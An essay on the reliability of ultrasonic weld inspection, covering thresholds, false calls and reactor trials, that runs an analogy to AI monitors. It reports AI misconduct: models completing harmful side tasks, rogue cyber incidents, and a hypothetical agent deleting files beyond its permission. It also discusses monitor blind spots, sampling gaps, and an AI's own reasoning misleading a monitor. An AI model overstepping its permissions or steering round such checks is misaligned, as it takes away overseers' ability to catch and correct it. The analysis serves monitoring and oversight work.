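If a bright spot in an ultrasonic image peaks at 50 units, and the surrounding noise averages 10 and peaks at 26, the signal-to-noise ratio is (50 − 10)/(26 − 10), or 2.5, which is a typical threshold for titanium billets.

A simple model shows how the threshold and the number of false calls are related. Divide the metal into N cells, each small enough to give one independent noise reading. If many small grain echoes add up at random in each cell, the height of the total follows a Rayleigh distribution, and the chance that it exceeds a threshold t is e^(−t²/2s²). The parameter s is the most common noise height. The expected number of false calls is then

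N × e^(−t²/2s²)

With 10,000 cells, setting the expected number of false calls to 1 gives a threshold of t = s√(2 ln 10,000), or about 4.29s. If the inspector halves that threshold to about 2.15s, the chance of a false call in each cell rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and the expected number of false calls rises from 1 to 1,000.

Inspecting more metal has a much smaller effect. Inspecting a hundred times the volume, for a total of a million cells, raises the threshold for one expected false call by 22%, or about 1.8 decibels, to 5.26s.

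If a flaw's own echo has a steady height, that height must be somewhat above the threshold for reliable detection, because noise sometimes raises the combined peak and sometimes lowers it. For a 90% chance of detection, the echo must be about 5.5s high with the threshold at 4.29s, and about 3.2s high with the threshold halved. Halving the threshold therefore lets the inspector find reflectors that return about 60% as much sound, but it adds 999 false calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous those weaker reflectors are and how quickly someone can dismiss a false call.

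The model assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere, which is often untrue. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 cells lie in a coarse patch, such as a macrozone in titanium, where the noise parameter is 2s. A threshold of 4.29s is only 2.15 times the local parameter, so one in ten of those cells will exceed it. The patch produces ten false calls, compared with about one from the rest of the metal.

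The inspector could raise the threshold everywhere to about 6.1s, which would leave only one false call in the patch but would also hide flaws in the quiet metal. A threshold based on the local signal-to-noise ratio rises only where the noise does. But a flaw inside the patch must then return twice as much sound as one outside it to be flagged. This loss of sensitivity matters more if cracks are also more likely to start in the patch.

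The Rayleigh formula can also underestimate how often very high peaks occur when a few large grains dominate a cell. Neighbouring cells that share grains make the number of independent cells uncertain, but this matters less, because even a hundredfold error in that number shifts the threshold by less than 2 decibels. The formula does not cover echoes from weld roots, which are not random.

### Measuring detection and false calls

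The echo height of a real crack varies, so owners need trials to learn what an inspection will find. These trials usually produce a probability-of-detection curve, which plots the chance of detection against flaw size. The matching measure of error is the false-call rate, the number of false calls per metre of weld or other unit of inspected material.

*Results of Blind Testing* (Meyer and Heasler, 2017) reports a large trial on reactor components. Fourteen teams made 71 inspections of test blocks without knowing where the flaws were. The organisers drew a box around each flaw, with a small margin for position error, and counted a hit if a team's reported indication overlapped the box. They counted indications that missed every box as false calls.

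They then fitted a curve to the hits and misses. It has a non-zero value at a depth of zero, where there is no flaw to find, and that value is the probability of a false call. The results for welds between different metals were:

| Pipe and side inspected | 0 mm | 5 mm deep | 10 mm | 15 mm | 30 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pipes, from outside | 6% | 28% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Larger pipes, from inside | 5% | 22% | 59% | 88% | 100% |
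| Larger pipes, from outside | 5% | 10% | 20% | 34% | 79% |

The teams detected 65% of the 403 flaw observations in these welds and made 1.2 false calls per metre. This overall detection rate is little use to an owner inspecting a large pipe from outside for 10 mm cracks, since the teams found only a fifth of those. Conditions were also easier than in a power station, because the blocks had nearly ideal surfaces and all the cracks were manufactured.

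Individual procedures detected anywhere from 25% to 96% of the flaws. Some of that range reflects which blocks each team inspected, and the lowest score came from the only procedure without a formal qualification, on 12 observations. But teams that inspected the same flaws also got very different results. On the two smaller pipes, one phased-array procedure had a 97% chance of detecting a 10 mm crack, while one conventional procedure had a 23% chance. The phased-array procedure also had a slightly lower fitted false-call probability, at 6% against 8%. Lowering the threshold within a single procedure gives more hits and more false calls, but a better procedure can give more hits and fewer false calls.

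Trials like this need many flaws. In a standard NASA test, an inspector must find the flaws in all 29 flawed specimens to show with 95% confidence that the probability of detection exceeds 90%. An inspector with exactly a 90% chance on each specimen would find all 29 only 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). NASA also gives examples with a recommended false-call limit of 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the false-call rate is below 1% would take 299 blank specimens and no false calls.

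Tests for individual inspectors are often much smaller. NRC's *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* calculates how often they give the wrong result. An inspector who detects only half of all cracks has a nearly 20% chance of passing a test that requires finding four cracks out of five, and a 5% chance if the test requires eight out of ten. Requiring five out of five would fail almost all such inspectors, but also 23% of those who detect 95% of cracks. The committee that wrote the American rules knew this and accepted short tests as a screen, partly because good test pieces are expensive.

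If the trial records echo heights as well as hits and misses, an analyst can work out afterwards what a different threshold would have caught. The US defence handbook on the subject covers both kinds of data, and the outputs listed for Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms* include curves showing the trade-off between noise and detection. Likewise, a developer who saves an AI monitor's scores, and not only its yes-or-no verdicts, can evaluate a new threshold without running the test again.

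Precision doesn't carry over from a trial to a working plant, because the organisers put far more cracks in the blocks than a plant would have. In pipework with one crack per kilometre of weld, a team performing at the trial's average would make 1,200 false calls per kilometre and have a 65% chance of finding the crack, or roughly 1,850 false calls for every crack found. The team would be as skilled as in the trial, but nearly all of its reports would be wrong unless it checked them further.

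### First-stage results for two AI monitors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives similar figures for the two monitors that examined the company's internal use of its models in April, including Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor was given only the model's output, including its reasoning, while the other was also given the prompt. At first the second monitor gave its verdict without reasoning, but Anthropic later switched to a version that reasoned first.

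| | Output only | Prompt and output, early version | Prompt and output, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic flagged | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Synthetic harmful cases flagged | 72% | 92% | 100% |

The first row is close to a false-call rate. It also includes any real misconduct in the traffic, but that is probably a tiny share. The second row is a detection rate on cases the company created for testing, much as a machinist cuts a notch in a calibration block. The output-only monitor judged single passages of reasoning and the other monitor judged transcripts, so the 72% and the 92% don't show which monitor is better.

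According to Anthropic, in some of the passages that the output-only monitor missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Whether those should count as true cases is debatable, since nothing harmful followed. The company wanted to catch them when the signal was clear, so it counted them as misses. On conversations with three models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, the same monitor caught three out of three. That is weak evidence by NASA's standard, because a monitor that caught only 37% of such conversations would catch all three about one time in twenty.

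The later version of the second monitor flagged about three times as much traffic as the early one. On 69 test runs in which Mythos Preview had completed a harmful side task, detection rose from 70% to 93%. On seven real internal transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk, the later version caught five and the early one six, a difference too small to mean anything. Anthropic gives only one flag rate for each version, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better judgment and how much from a lower threshold. To separate them, the company would have to adjust the early version until it flagged 1% of traffic, as the later one did, then compare the two on the same cases.

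The synthetic cases may also be easier to spot than real ones. The harmful purpose may be plainer in a transcript written as a test than in a real run where the system drifts into harmful behavior while trying to finish its task. Inspectors have the same problem with machined notches, which reflect sound more cleanly than tight cracks do.

It can also be unclear what unit a flag rate applies to. If the 1% applies to single exchanges, a task with 100 exchanges has a 63% chance of at least one flag, assuming the flags are independent. In practice they probably cluster, which would lower that figure. But long tasks still give a monitor more chances both to be wrong and to catch real harm, just as a larger volume of metal gives noise more chances to cross the threshold.

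Detection rates also apply only to what a monitor examines. In April the second monitor examined a 25% sample of the consequential actions in the most common coding tools, along with everything the first monitor flagged. A harmful run with one such action would have a 25% chance of being sampled, while a run with ten would have a 94% chance. Outside those tools the samples were much smaller. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same sampling rates and estimates that about half the text from the coding tools reached this monitor at some point. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

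The reactor guide dealt with a similar gap. Inspectors sometimes blanked out echoes from the first inch of metal below the surface, where a flaw could be deep enough to require repair, so the NRC asked owners to report any volume they had not effectively examined. The NRC's rule about changed components is also relevant, because the second monitor had switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 by August, and the April detection rates were measured with the older model.

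### Ten true cases in a million

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain harmful conduct. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the benign ones, roughly matching the better of Anthropic's monitors.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Benign | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

The precision is 9 out of 10,009, or 0.09%, so a reviewer would have to go through about 1,100 flags for each true case. The monitor wrongly flags only one benign transcript in a hundred, but there are 100,000 times as many benign transcripts as true ones.

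The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold. What that costs depends on how far the scores of true cases overlap with those of benign ones. As an illustration, suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that the current threshold gives the 90% and the 1% above. Moving the threshold then has these effects:

| Benign transcripts flagged | Benign flags | True cases flagged, of 10 | Precision |
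|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.6 | 4.4% |
| 0.00013% | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 50% |

The first tenfold cut in benign flags loses two of the ten true cases, and the next loses two or three more. By the time half the flags are true, the monitor misses more than eight. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly. If one harmless activity produces most of the high scores, as a coarse patch does in metal, treating that activity separately could remove many flags while losing few true cases. A monitor that gives only a few distinct scores may not allow fine adjustment of the level. The developer has to measure the actual trade-off by placing known true cases, called seeded cases, among the ordinary transcripts.

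A monitor can be useful even with a precision of 0.09%. Before the monitor ran, any given transcript had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a true case. A flag raises that chance to about 1 in 1,100, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in a million. The 10,009 flagged transcripts contain nine true cases, while a random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 on average.

A monitor's precision also depends on how common harmful transcripts are. If 10,000 of the million transcripts were harmful instead of 10, the same monitor would flag 9,000 of them and 9,900 benign ones, for a precision of 48%. A monitor's precision could therefore fall sharply because the company's models had improved and produced fewer harmful transcripts.

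Critics of low precision often treat each flag as a verdict, which is fair for a monitor that blocks actions immediately, because each benign flag interrupts someone's work. A flag that only sends a transcript for another look is closer to an echo above the recording level. It has to be worth the effort of that look, which can be very little if a further automated check does it. Better reasons to call a monitor bad are that it misses many seeded cases, or that another monitor catches the same cases with far fewer flags.

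Anthropic's two large searches show how little we can learn from precision without that information. By The Next Web's figures, the first pass of the internet search flagged 1.9% of the transcripts, or 2.3 million for each serious incident, while the biology search flagged at a rate about 2,000 times lower. Staff found no clear misuse in the biology transcripts they read. The internet search wasn't necessarily worse, since a wide first pass makes sense when a model will do the next round of checking.

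The internet search provided a small test of detection, and it found all four known incidents again. But a search that caught only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in twenty. No threshold would have helped the earlier, smaller review find the fourth incident, which dated from January, because that review left out the batch containing it. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company came across that batch only in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group.

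## Working out what caused an indication

Once an echo rises above the recording level, the inspector has to find out what caused it. Near the root of a pipe weld, the usual candidates are a crack, the root, grain noise and the counterbore. A counterbore is a short stretch at the end of a pipe where a machinist has widened the bore so that two pipes line up for welding. The step or slope where it ends, a little way back from the weld, reflects sound much as a crack does.

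Suppose a stainless steel pipe has a wall 15 mm thick. On the inner surface, the root bead reaches 2 mm to either side of the weld's centre line, and the counterbore ends 12 mm from it. An inspector with a 45-degree shear-wave probe gets an echo from somewhere near the root. No single check will identify the source, so the inspector makes several. These are the usual results:

| Check | Crack beside the weld | Weld root | Counterbore | Grain noise |
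|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot the position | Inner surface, between weld and counterbore | At the centre line or just past it | At the machined step | Anywhere, often in the weld metal |
| Move the probe along the weld | Height and distance vary; the echo stops where the crack ends | Fairly steady | Steady | Comes and goes within millimetres |
| Rotate the probe | A jagged crack keeps reflecting; a smooth one fades | Fades quickly | Fades quickly | Changes irregularly |
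| Change the beam angle | Same position, though height may change a lot | Same position | Same position | Usually vanishes or moves |
| Look for a tip echo | A weak second echo from higher in the wall | None | None | Stray peaks that can pass for one |
| Test from the other side | Same position, if sound gets through the weld | Plots on the opposite side of the centre line | Usually no echo | No match |
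| Compare the rest of the pipe and old records | Local and new | All the way round, and old | All the way round, and old | Similar noise elsewhere and in old records |

### Plotting the echo on the weld profile

The echo comes from 21.2 mm along the beam, so the reflector is 21.2 × cos 45°, or 15 mm, below the outer surface and the same distance ahead of the probe. At that depth, it must be on the inner surface. Since the probe is 20 mm from the centre line, the reflector is 5 mm from the centre line and 3 mm outside the root bead. Stress corrosion cracks, which grow in steel under tension in corrosive water, usually start in this strip between the weld and the counterbore.

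The result depends on the accuracy of the profile the inspector plots it on. If the centre line is 3 mm out, the echo could come from the edge of the root. A sloping outer surface also changes the beam angle. On one test nozzle in the NRC's *Evaluating Flaw Detectability Under Limited-Coverage Conditions* (2023), the surface under the probe sloped by 7 degrees, which turned a 45-degree beam into one of 38 degrees. Inspectors therefore measure the wall thickness and surface shape instead of relying on the nominal dimensions.

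An early trial suggests that careful plotting helps inspectors identify flaws. *A Study of In-Service Ultrasonic Inspection Practice for BWR Piping Welds* (Reinhart, 1977) describes how five inspection companies each examined 16 pipe samples from boiling water reactors twice, first with their own procedure and then with a common one. The organisers disguised the samples between rounds, and laboratory staff later cut up the suspect ones to see what was in them. The teams that identified flaws best had drawn their echoes carefully on cross-sections of the weld and used each echo's position to decide what it was. This is an observation from only five teams, not a controlled comparison.

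The same trial shows how much depends on interpretation. Five samples contained stress corrosion cracks, and the teams inspected these samples 50 times in total. They recorded an echo in the right place in 43 of these inspections but called it a crack in only 28. In 15 of the 22 failures, therefore, the team had found the echo but had not called it a crack. Reinhart did not count a report of a "linear indication" as a crack, although a plant owner might well have followed it up.

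The teams also reported cracks 23 times in 90 inspections of nine pipe samples that had no cracks or major fabrication faults. Four of those reports came from a sample with abrupt changes of shape on its inner surface. Seven came from a sample in which sectioning revealed a barely visible gap between two layers of weld metal. In those seven cases, the teams detected a real reflector but mistook it for a crack.

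### Moving and turning the probe

As the probe slides along the weld, the echo from a smooth machined step stays at about the same height and distance. A stress corrosion crack follows the boundaries between grains, so its face consists of many small facets pointing in different directions. Different facets reflect the beam as the probe moves, which makes the echo change erratically in height and position. When the inspector rotates the probe, some facets still face it, so the crack's echo often remains at angles where the weld root's echo would disappear.

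Heasler, Taylor and colleagues found in *Ultrasonic Inspection Reliability for Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracks* (1990) that this test usually worked on sound welds. The most common misleading pattern was a pair of echoes from the root that looked like a crack with the root behind it. Unlike a crack's echoes, these did not persist under rotation, so an inspector could classify them correctly.

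The test failed on one weld, where 70% of the inspectors saw something suspicious at a single spot and 35% called it a crack. The researchers cut out a plug of metal there, polished it and found no crack. The only explanation they thought plausible was that sound had bounced off the inside of the pipe, then scattered from the lower part of the weld to the upper part and back to the probe. The echo was strong even with the probe turned 45 degrees, and it jumped up and down as if it came from facets, so an inspector who followed the textbook would have had good reason to call it a crack.

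Inspectors may also need to rotate the probe to detect a crack. One of Reinhart's samples had a crack at 45 degrees to the weld that reached 75% of the way through the wall. None of the five teams recorded it with their own procedures, which scanned parallel and perpendicular to the weld. When they used the common procedure, which required swivelling the probe by about 45 degrees to each side, only one team recorded an echo and none called it a crack. Laboratory staff could detect such cracks once the probe faced them squarely. Reinhart considered cracks lying entirely at an angle to the weld to be very rare, but this one shows that the height of an echo may be a poor measure of a crack's depth.

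### Changing the angle and looking for the tip

A crack that starts at the inner surface forms a corner with it that reflects sound straight back. The upper end of the crack also scatters a little sound in all directions, producing a tip echo. If the crack in the example is upright and 5 mm deep, its tip is 10 mm below the outer surface. The tip echo comes from 10 / cos 45°, or 14.1 mm, along the beam, and peaks when the probe is 5 mm nearer to the weld than for the corner echo. Neither a root nor a counterbore has an upper end inside the wall, so a genuine tip echo is strong evidence of a crack.

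Tip echoes are often hardly taller than the grain noise. Heasler and colleagues gave eight inspectors 13 places with crack-like echoes and asked them to measure the depth of each crack. The inspectors knew that some places might be sound and that they could answer "0%". Three places were sound, but nobody answered "0%" for any of them, and the average depth reported there was 32% of the wall. The only "0%" answer was for a crack that went 23% of the way through the wall. The researchers suggest that, under the pressure of a test, inspectors mistook noise for the tip echo they were looking for.

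A tip echo may also be the only echo an inspector sees. In one of the NRC's test pieces, three cracks with depths between 38% and 75% of the wall thickness returned recognisable echoes only from their upper parts. Analysts could not identify any echo from the bottom 38 mm of the deepest crack. On a plot, these cracks look like old welding faults buried in the metal. Technicians used to routinely dismiss echoes from that region because they expected cracks to show at the inner surface. Inspectors can also mistake buried welding flaws for cracks. In 2008, investigators found that several suspected cracks in retired reactor nozzles were buried welding flaws from construction.

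Changing the beam angle helps with cracks that don't face the beam squarely. In an NRC simulation, tilting a crack by 22 degrees instead of 19 reduced its echo by about a third. Some cracks are hard to size from any angle. A crack in a reactor's feedwater nozzle had grown in an S shape, and inspectors using two angles mistook an echo 44% of the way through the wall for the crack's tip. Metallurgists cut the nozzle open and found that the crack extended through 84% of the wall. In later simulations, the strongest echo came from the middle of the crack, and the echo from the tip was too faint to notice on an ordinary trace.

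Adding more beam angles to a combined image can hide a defect. Beams within about 40 degrees of vertical return a lot of clutter from the inner surface. In one combined image, this clutter hid a crack that went through a fifth of the wall, and the crack became clear when the analyst removed all the angles below 45 degrees. The inspector should therefore look at each angle separately before concluding that a combined image shows only geometry.

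Mode-converted echoes offer another clue. When a wave strikes a surface at a slant, part of it can change from a shear wave to a compression wave, which travels nearly twice as fast. Some probes use this by sending a steep shear wave to the inner surface, where part of it converts to a compression wave that travels back up through the wall at a shallow angle. A crack with some height reflects this wave, but a low root bead or counterbore usually doesn't. Conversion can also happen unintentionally, and if the inspector assumes the wrong wave speed for part of the path, the echo will appear on the plot where there is no reflector.

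### The other side, the rest of the pipe and the records

Testing from both sides of the weld distinguishes some sources, such as the root bead and a crack. From each side, the beam passes the centre line and reflects from the far face of the root bead, so the two plots fall on opposite sides of the centre line. A crack should plot in the same place both times.

In stainless steel, an inspector can rely on an echo from the far side much more than on the absence of one. Heasler and colleagues found that inspectors testing from the far side, through the weld, did no better than chance. Even in the NRC's tests, where the analyst knew the location of every flaw, the detection rate fell from 93% for a full examination to 57% from the far side. If the far-side test shows nothing, the original echo could still come from a crack.

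Next, the inspector can follow the echo around the pipe. A root or counterbore normally continues all the way round, while a crack stops. This is a poor guide when the crack is long. Heasler's samples included cracks averaging more than 180 mm, and inspectors detected them about as often as shorter cracks of similar depth. But they were much less confident in their calls on the long ones and tended to report them as short. One possible reason is that a long, continuous echo looks like part of the weld's shape. The inspectors also had little to compare it with, because the organisers had masked most samples, leaving only about an eighth of the pipe accessible.

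Records from before the pipe entered service can settle the question if they show the same echo at the same place. Reinhart's teams had no records and thought that fabrication data would have prevented many of their false calls. The NRC advises an analyst who suspects an old welding fault to look for it on the construction X-rays, since a crack that formed later should not appear on them. Not finding the fault is weaker evidence, because X-rays can miss one. The gap between weld layers that misled Reinhart's teams probably did not show up on X-rays because of its size, position and orientation.

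A fall in echo height since the last inspection does not rule out a growing crack. In work on tilted cracks that the NRC cites, the response varied so widely with tilt and depth that a crack could return a weaker echo at each inspection as it grew.

### Dismissing an echo by its cause

Article 4 of Section V of the American boiler and pressure vessel code has a rule for classifying an echo as geometric. The inspector must interpret the area according to the examination procedure, plot and verify the reflector's position, draw a cross-section showing the reflector and features such as the root and counterbore, and review the fabrication or weld preparation drawings. The inspector still records a geometric indication, with its identity, greatest height, location and extent.

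In these steps, an inspector dismisses an echo because they have found its benign cause, not because it is weak. Inspectors do use echo height at an earlier stage, since they don't need to explain echoes below the evaluation level.

ISO 23279, an international standard on characterising flaws in welds, makes more use of height. It deals mainly with reflectors inside the weld, and its purpose is to sort them into planar ones, such as cracks, and non-planar ones, such as slag and pores. The sequence has five stages:

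1. Leave very weak echoes unclassified.
2. Classify very strong echoes as planar.
3. Compare the echo's height from different directions, mainly to pick out places where the weld metal has not fused.
4. Examine the shape of the echo on the trace, mainly to pick out slag and other inclusions.
5. Watch how that shape changes as the probe moves, mainly to pick out clusters of pores.

The inspector can treat a reflector as dangerous because of a strong echo, but needs more evidence than a moderately weak echo to treat it as safe. The inspector dismisses only the very weakest echoes on height alone, which is the same compromise as using a recording level.

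The trials give good reasons to judge an indication by its cause rather than by the height of its echo. Deep cracks can reflect little sound if they are tilted or skewed, and most of the missed cracks in Reinhart's trial had produced an echo that the team failed to recognise. But no trial has compared inspectors who had to name a cause with inspectors who could dismiss weak echoes, so nobody has measured how much judging by cause improves results.

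A harmless reflector can be in the same place as a harmful one. In one NRC test piece, a crack started at the edge of the root, and its echo merged with the root's. The only separate sign of the crack was a weak tip echo, which disappeared when the probe couldn't move freely. An inspector who attributed the merged echo to the root alone would have missed the crack. A benign explanation therefore has to account for everything the inspector sees, including how the echo moves and how far it extends. The inspector also has to ask whether a crack beside the root would have been visible at all.

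Sometimes the inspector can't find a cause, as with the weld that scattered sound internally. Under the principle, the indication then stays open until another inspection method can resolve it, which costs money and may lead to an unnecessary repair. Even ordinary dismissals take time. Heasler and colleagues found that uncracked samples took an average of 55 minutes and cracked ones 51, though they had expected uncracked samples to take about half as long as cracked ones.

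### How often skilled inspectors get it right

Heasler's trial ran from May to October 1985. It involved twelve inspectors with ordinary manual equipment and three operators of more advanced systems. All but one of the manual inspectors had passed a qualification test on stress corrosion cracks. They examined stainless steel pipe samples with laboratory-grown cracks, working at a bench and with no strict time limit. The organisers scored the results in 75 mm lengths of weld, each either cracked or blank. These are some of the results when the inspector had access to the cracked side:

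| Inspector | Cracked lengths reported | Blank lengths reported as cracked |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 8% |
| 6 and 9 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 and 5 | 77% | 0% |
| 14 | 69% | 54% |
| 11 | 36% | 14% |
| 2 | 27% | 19% |
| Average of all 15 | 67% | 21% |

Heasler and colleagues defined good performance as more than 80% detection with less than 20% false calls. Only inspectors 6, 9 and 15 met that standard, and inspectors 2, 11 and 14 were not clearly better than chance. I would hesitate to rank inspectors 6 and 9 above 3 and 5, who each found about one crack fewer but made no false calls. Each score is based on so few cracks that the 90% confidence limits for a score of 85% run from 59% to 97%. Even so, the scores varied too much across the whole group for luck to explain the differences.

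The best inspectors were better at telling cracks from sound welds. They did not find more cracks just by reporting more echoes, since their false-call rates were below average. Training had not improved this ability in inspectors as a group. In an earlier trial, held before the qualification test existed and using some of the same samples, inspectors detected 49% of the cracks with a 6% false-call rate. The manual inspectors in 1985 detected 65% with a 22% false-call rate. According to the analysis, they had become more willing to call an echo a crack but no better at recognising cracks.

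Selection looked more promising. The researchers estimated that only about a quarter of the 1985 group would pass a later, stricter version of the test, and that those who passed would average 86% detection and 14% false calls.

PARENT, the large trial on reactor components described earlier, took place about three decades later with newer equipment. Its results are not directly comparable, because the welds joined different metals and the scoring differed, but the teams again varied widely. On the smaller pipes, the two highest-scoring teams found 96% and 93% of the flaws, but one made no false calls and the other made 2.4 per metre.

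Some teams inspected the same small pipes with both phased arrays and conventional probes, which allows a rough comparison of people and equipment. In Meyer and Heasler's fitted curves, one team had an 84% chance of detecting a 10 mm crack with a phased array and 81% with conventional probes. Another team had 33% and 23%. Between these two teams, the team mattered far more than the equipment, though "team" here includes the written procedure and settings as well as the inspector's judgment. Meyer and Heasler could not separate these influences and called for further work.

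The unqualified procedure scored lowest, and it was also the only conventional procedure that used a single beam angle. This is at best slight evidence for using several angles, because a qualified team that used several was about as bad at finding 10 mm cracks.

Both trials probably understate what inspectors can do when they have full records and can examine the whole pipe. They also leave out the heat, radiation and awkward access of a working reactor. Plants may not notice when an inspector wrongly dismisses an echo. In the 1985 trial, eight of the twelve manual inspectors expected someone to recheck their work if they reported a rejectable flaw, but only one expected a recheck after reporting nothing.

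### The same steps on a flagged transcript

Applying this reasoning to AI flags is an analogy, because the trials tested people who inspect pipes and there seem to be no comparable published trials of people who review flags.

Suppose a monitor flags a coding agent for deleting 4,000 files from shared storage. The command looks alarming by itself. The reviewer first reads the whole transcript to see where the command fits in the task, much as an inspector plots an echo to see where it lies in the weld. The reviewer finds that a user had asked the agent to clear temporary files more than 90 days old from one folder.

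The reviewer then establishes who authorised the task and what the permission covered. The user may have had no authority over that folder, or may have asked for the files to be archived. A project name or a "test" label isn't enough to establish this, as explained earlier. The reviewer can use the written request and the access rules to check what was permitted, just as an inspector uses the fabrication drawing to check what should be in the part.

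The reviewer next checks the agent's own claims. If the agent wrote that it had checked the dates and that a backup existed, the reviewer can confirm the dates in the storage log and the copy in the backup system. The reviewer can also look at similar past cases. If the same clean-up runs every week without complaint, an innocent explanation becomes more likely. But this comparison can mislead, as it can with a very long crack, because an agent that has overstepped its permission for months will also have a consistent history. If earlier reviewers closed those flags wrongly, a new reviewer who relies on their decisions will repeat the mistake.

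Finally, the reviewer names the benign cause in the disposition, in enough detail for someone else to check. "Looks like routine maintenance" is too vague. "The user asked for old temporary files to be removed from this folder, and the log records that the agent removed them" can be checked against the log. If the log records 3,988 deletions inside the folder and 12 outside it, the authorised clean-up explains only the 3,988. A reviewer who closes the whole flag on that basis leaves the other 12 unexplained, much as an inspector who attributes a whole indication to the weld root can miss a crack there.

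A low score from the monitor doesn't show that a flag has a benign cause either. The monitor may have read only part of the run, or the harmful step may be a small part of a long, otherwise proper task. A company with thousands of flags a week can't have a person explain every one, so it will need a score below which nobody reviews them. As in inspection, that cutoff reflects a decision about how much effort to spend, and the company should not record the flags below it as explained.

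The analogy is weakest on where the benign explanation comes from, because an AI system often explains its own behavior in its written reasoning and a crack has no equivalent. As the PyPI incident showed, that explanation can mislead a monitor, so the reviewer should look for the benign cause in evidence that the system under review did not write and could not have altered.

The 1985 results also suggest caution about training. If a company tells its reviewers to be more suspicious, they may escalate more harmless runs along with more harmful ones, and the company could mistake the extra catches for better judgment. To check whether judgment had improved, the company would have to give each reviewer a mix of seeded harmful runs and known benign ones, then count both the harmful runs they missed and the benign ones they escalated.

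## Confirming with a second method

An inspector can turn the probe, change its angle, and draw the weld to scale and still not know what produced an echo. The usual next step is to test the same spot with another method, which helps only if that method goes wrong for different reasons. If coarse grains produced the echo, another ultrasonic test through the same grains may also show a peak, so a second peak would add little evidence.

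### What each method responds to

| Method | Responds to | Usually detects | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic echo | Surfaces that reflect sound | Cracks that face the beam | Badly tilted cracks, small round pores |
| Radiography | Metal missing along the X-ray's path | Pores and slag | Tight cracks at an angle to the X-rays |
| Eddy current | Disturbed electric currents near the surface | Surface cracks, even narrow ones | Buried flaws |
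| Penetrant | Gaps that let in liquid | Open surface cracks | Buried, closed or clogged cracks |
| Time-of-flight diffraction | The delay of waves from a crack's tips | Cracks well inside the wall, and their height | Flaws just below the surface |

Radiography and ultrasonics differ most on cracks. A good radiograph of a 20 mm plate can show a change in thickness as small as about 2%, or 0.4 mm, so a pore 1 mm across leaves a clear spot. A crack 0.02 mm wide that leans 10 degrees away from the X-ray beam doesn't show even if it is 5 mm deep, because any one ray crosses only 0.02 / sin 10°, or 0.12 mm, of empty space. Sound reflects almost completely from the same narrow gap, but a round pore scatters it in every direction and returns little to the probe.

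NRC's *Applying Ultrasonic Testing in Lieu of Radiography for Volumetric Examination* compared ultrasonic phased arrays with X-rays on a small set of carbon steel welds. The phased arrays detected all but very small pores and slag, and were much better than X-rays at detecting flat flaws. But identifying the type of flaw from the ultrasonic data depended heavily on the analyst's experience, and X-rays may be better for this. An inspector might therefore use X-rays to help identify a flaw that ultrasonics found, even though X-rays alone would find fewer cracks.

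In eddy current testing, a coil carrying alternating current makes smaller currents circulate in the metal beneath it. A crack forces them to detour, which changes the coil's electrical response. The currents weaken with depth, and fall to 37% of their surface strength at

δ = √(ρ / πfμ)

where ρ is the metal's resistivity, f the frequency and μ its magnetic permeability. At 350 kHz in the nickel alloys of reactor welds, δ is about 0.9 mm. The method therefore tells the inspector little about anything several millimetres down. Coarse grains matter much less than they do for sound, but rough surfaces matter more, because the response changes whenever the coil lifts away from the metal. Some probes reduce this problem by comparing two crossed coils, since lifting the probe affects both coils alike.

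In a penetrant test, the inspector spreads a dye over the surface, waits for it to seep into any cracks, wipes off the excess and applies a powder that draws the trapped dye back out. The dye has to enter the crack, so the width of its opening matters more than its depth.

Time-of-flight diffraction uses two ultrasonic probes facing each other across the weld. One sends and the other picks up the faint waves that spread from the tips of a crack. If the probes are 2S apart and a tip lies midway between them at depth d, its wave arrives after

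t = 2√(S² + d²) / c

where c is the speed of sound. The inspector solves this for d and does not need the height of the echo, so a tilted crack is less of a problem. With S at 30 mm in steel, the wave from a tip 10 mm down arrives about 0.55 microseconds after the one that runs straight along the surface. For a tip 2 mm down the gap is 0.02 microseconds, and the two waves merge. The method also sends sound through the same grains as an ordinary probe, so in an austenitic weld it is a less independent check than an X-ray.

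### Requiring both methods or accepting either

Suppose two methods each detect 80% of cracks and falsely report a crack at 10% of crack-free places, and that their errors are independent. If the inspector reports a crack only when both methods do, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of cracks, and false calls fall to 1% of crack-free places. If the inspector reports a crack when either method does, the pair catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%, of cracks, but false calls rise to 19% of crack-free places.

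Whether to accept a finding from either test or require both depends on what happens next. If a report leads to another cheap test, accepting either makes sense. If it leads to cutting out a weld, the owner may want both. Organisations often require both without having decided to, because their second test examines only what the first reported. Both tests then have to detect a crack for it to count, so the second test can dismiss real cracks but can't find any that the first missed.

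These figures also assume independence, which is hard to get. If both methods have the same detection rate p, and their results on cracks have a correlation of r, the chance that both detect a crack is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 80% and r at 0.5, requiring both methods to flag a defect detects 72% of defects, and accepting either detects 88%. With the same correlation on sound metal, requiring both produces false calls at 5.5% of places, instead of the 1% obtained by multiplying the two false-call rates. Two methods that share a cause of error therefore produce the same false calls far more often than independent methods would.

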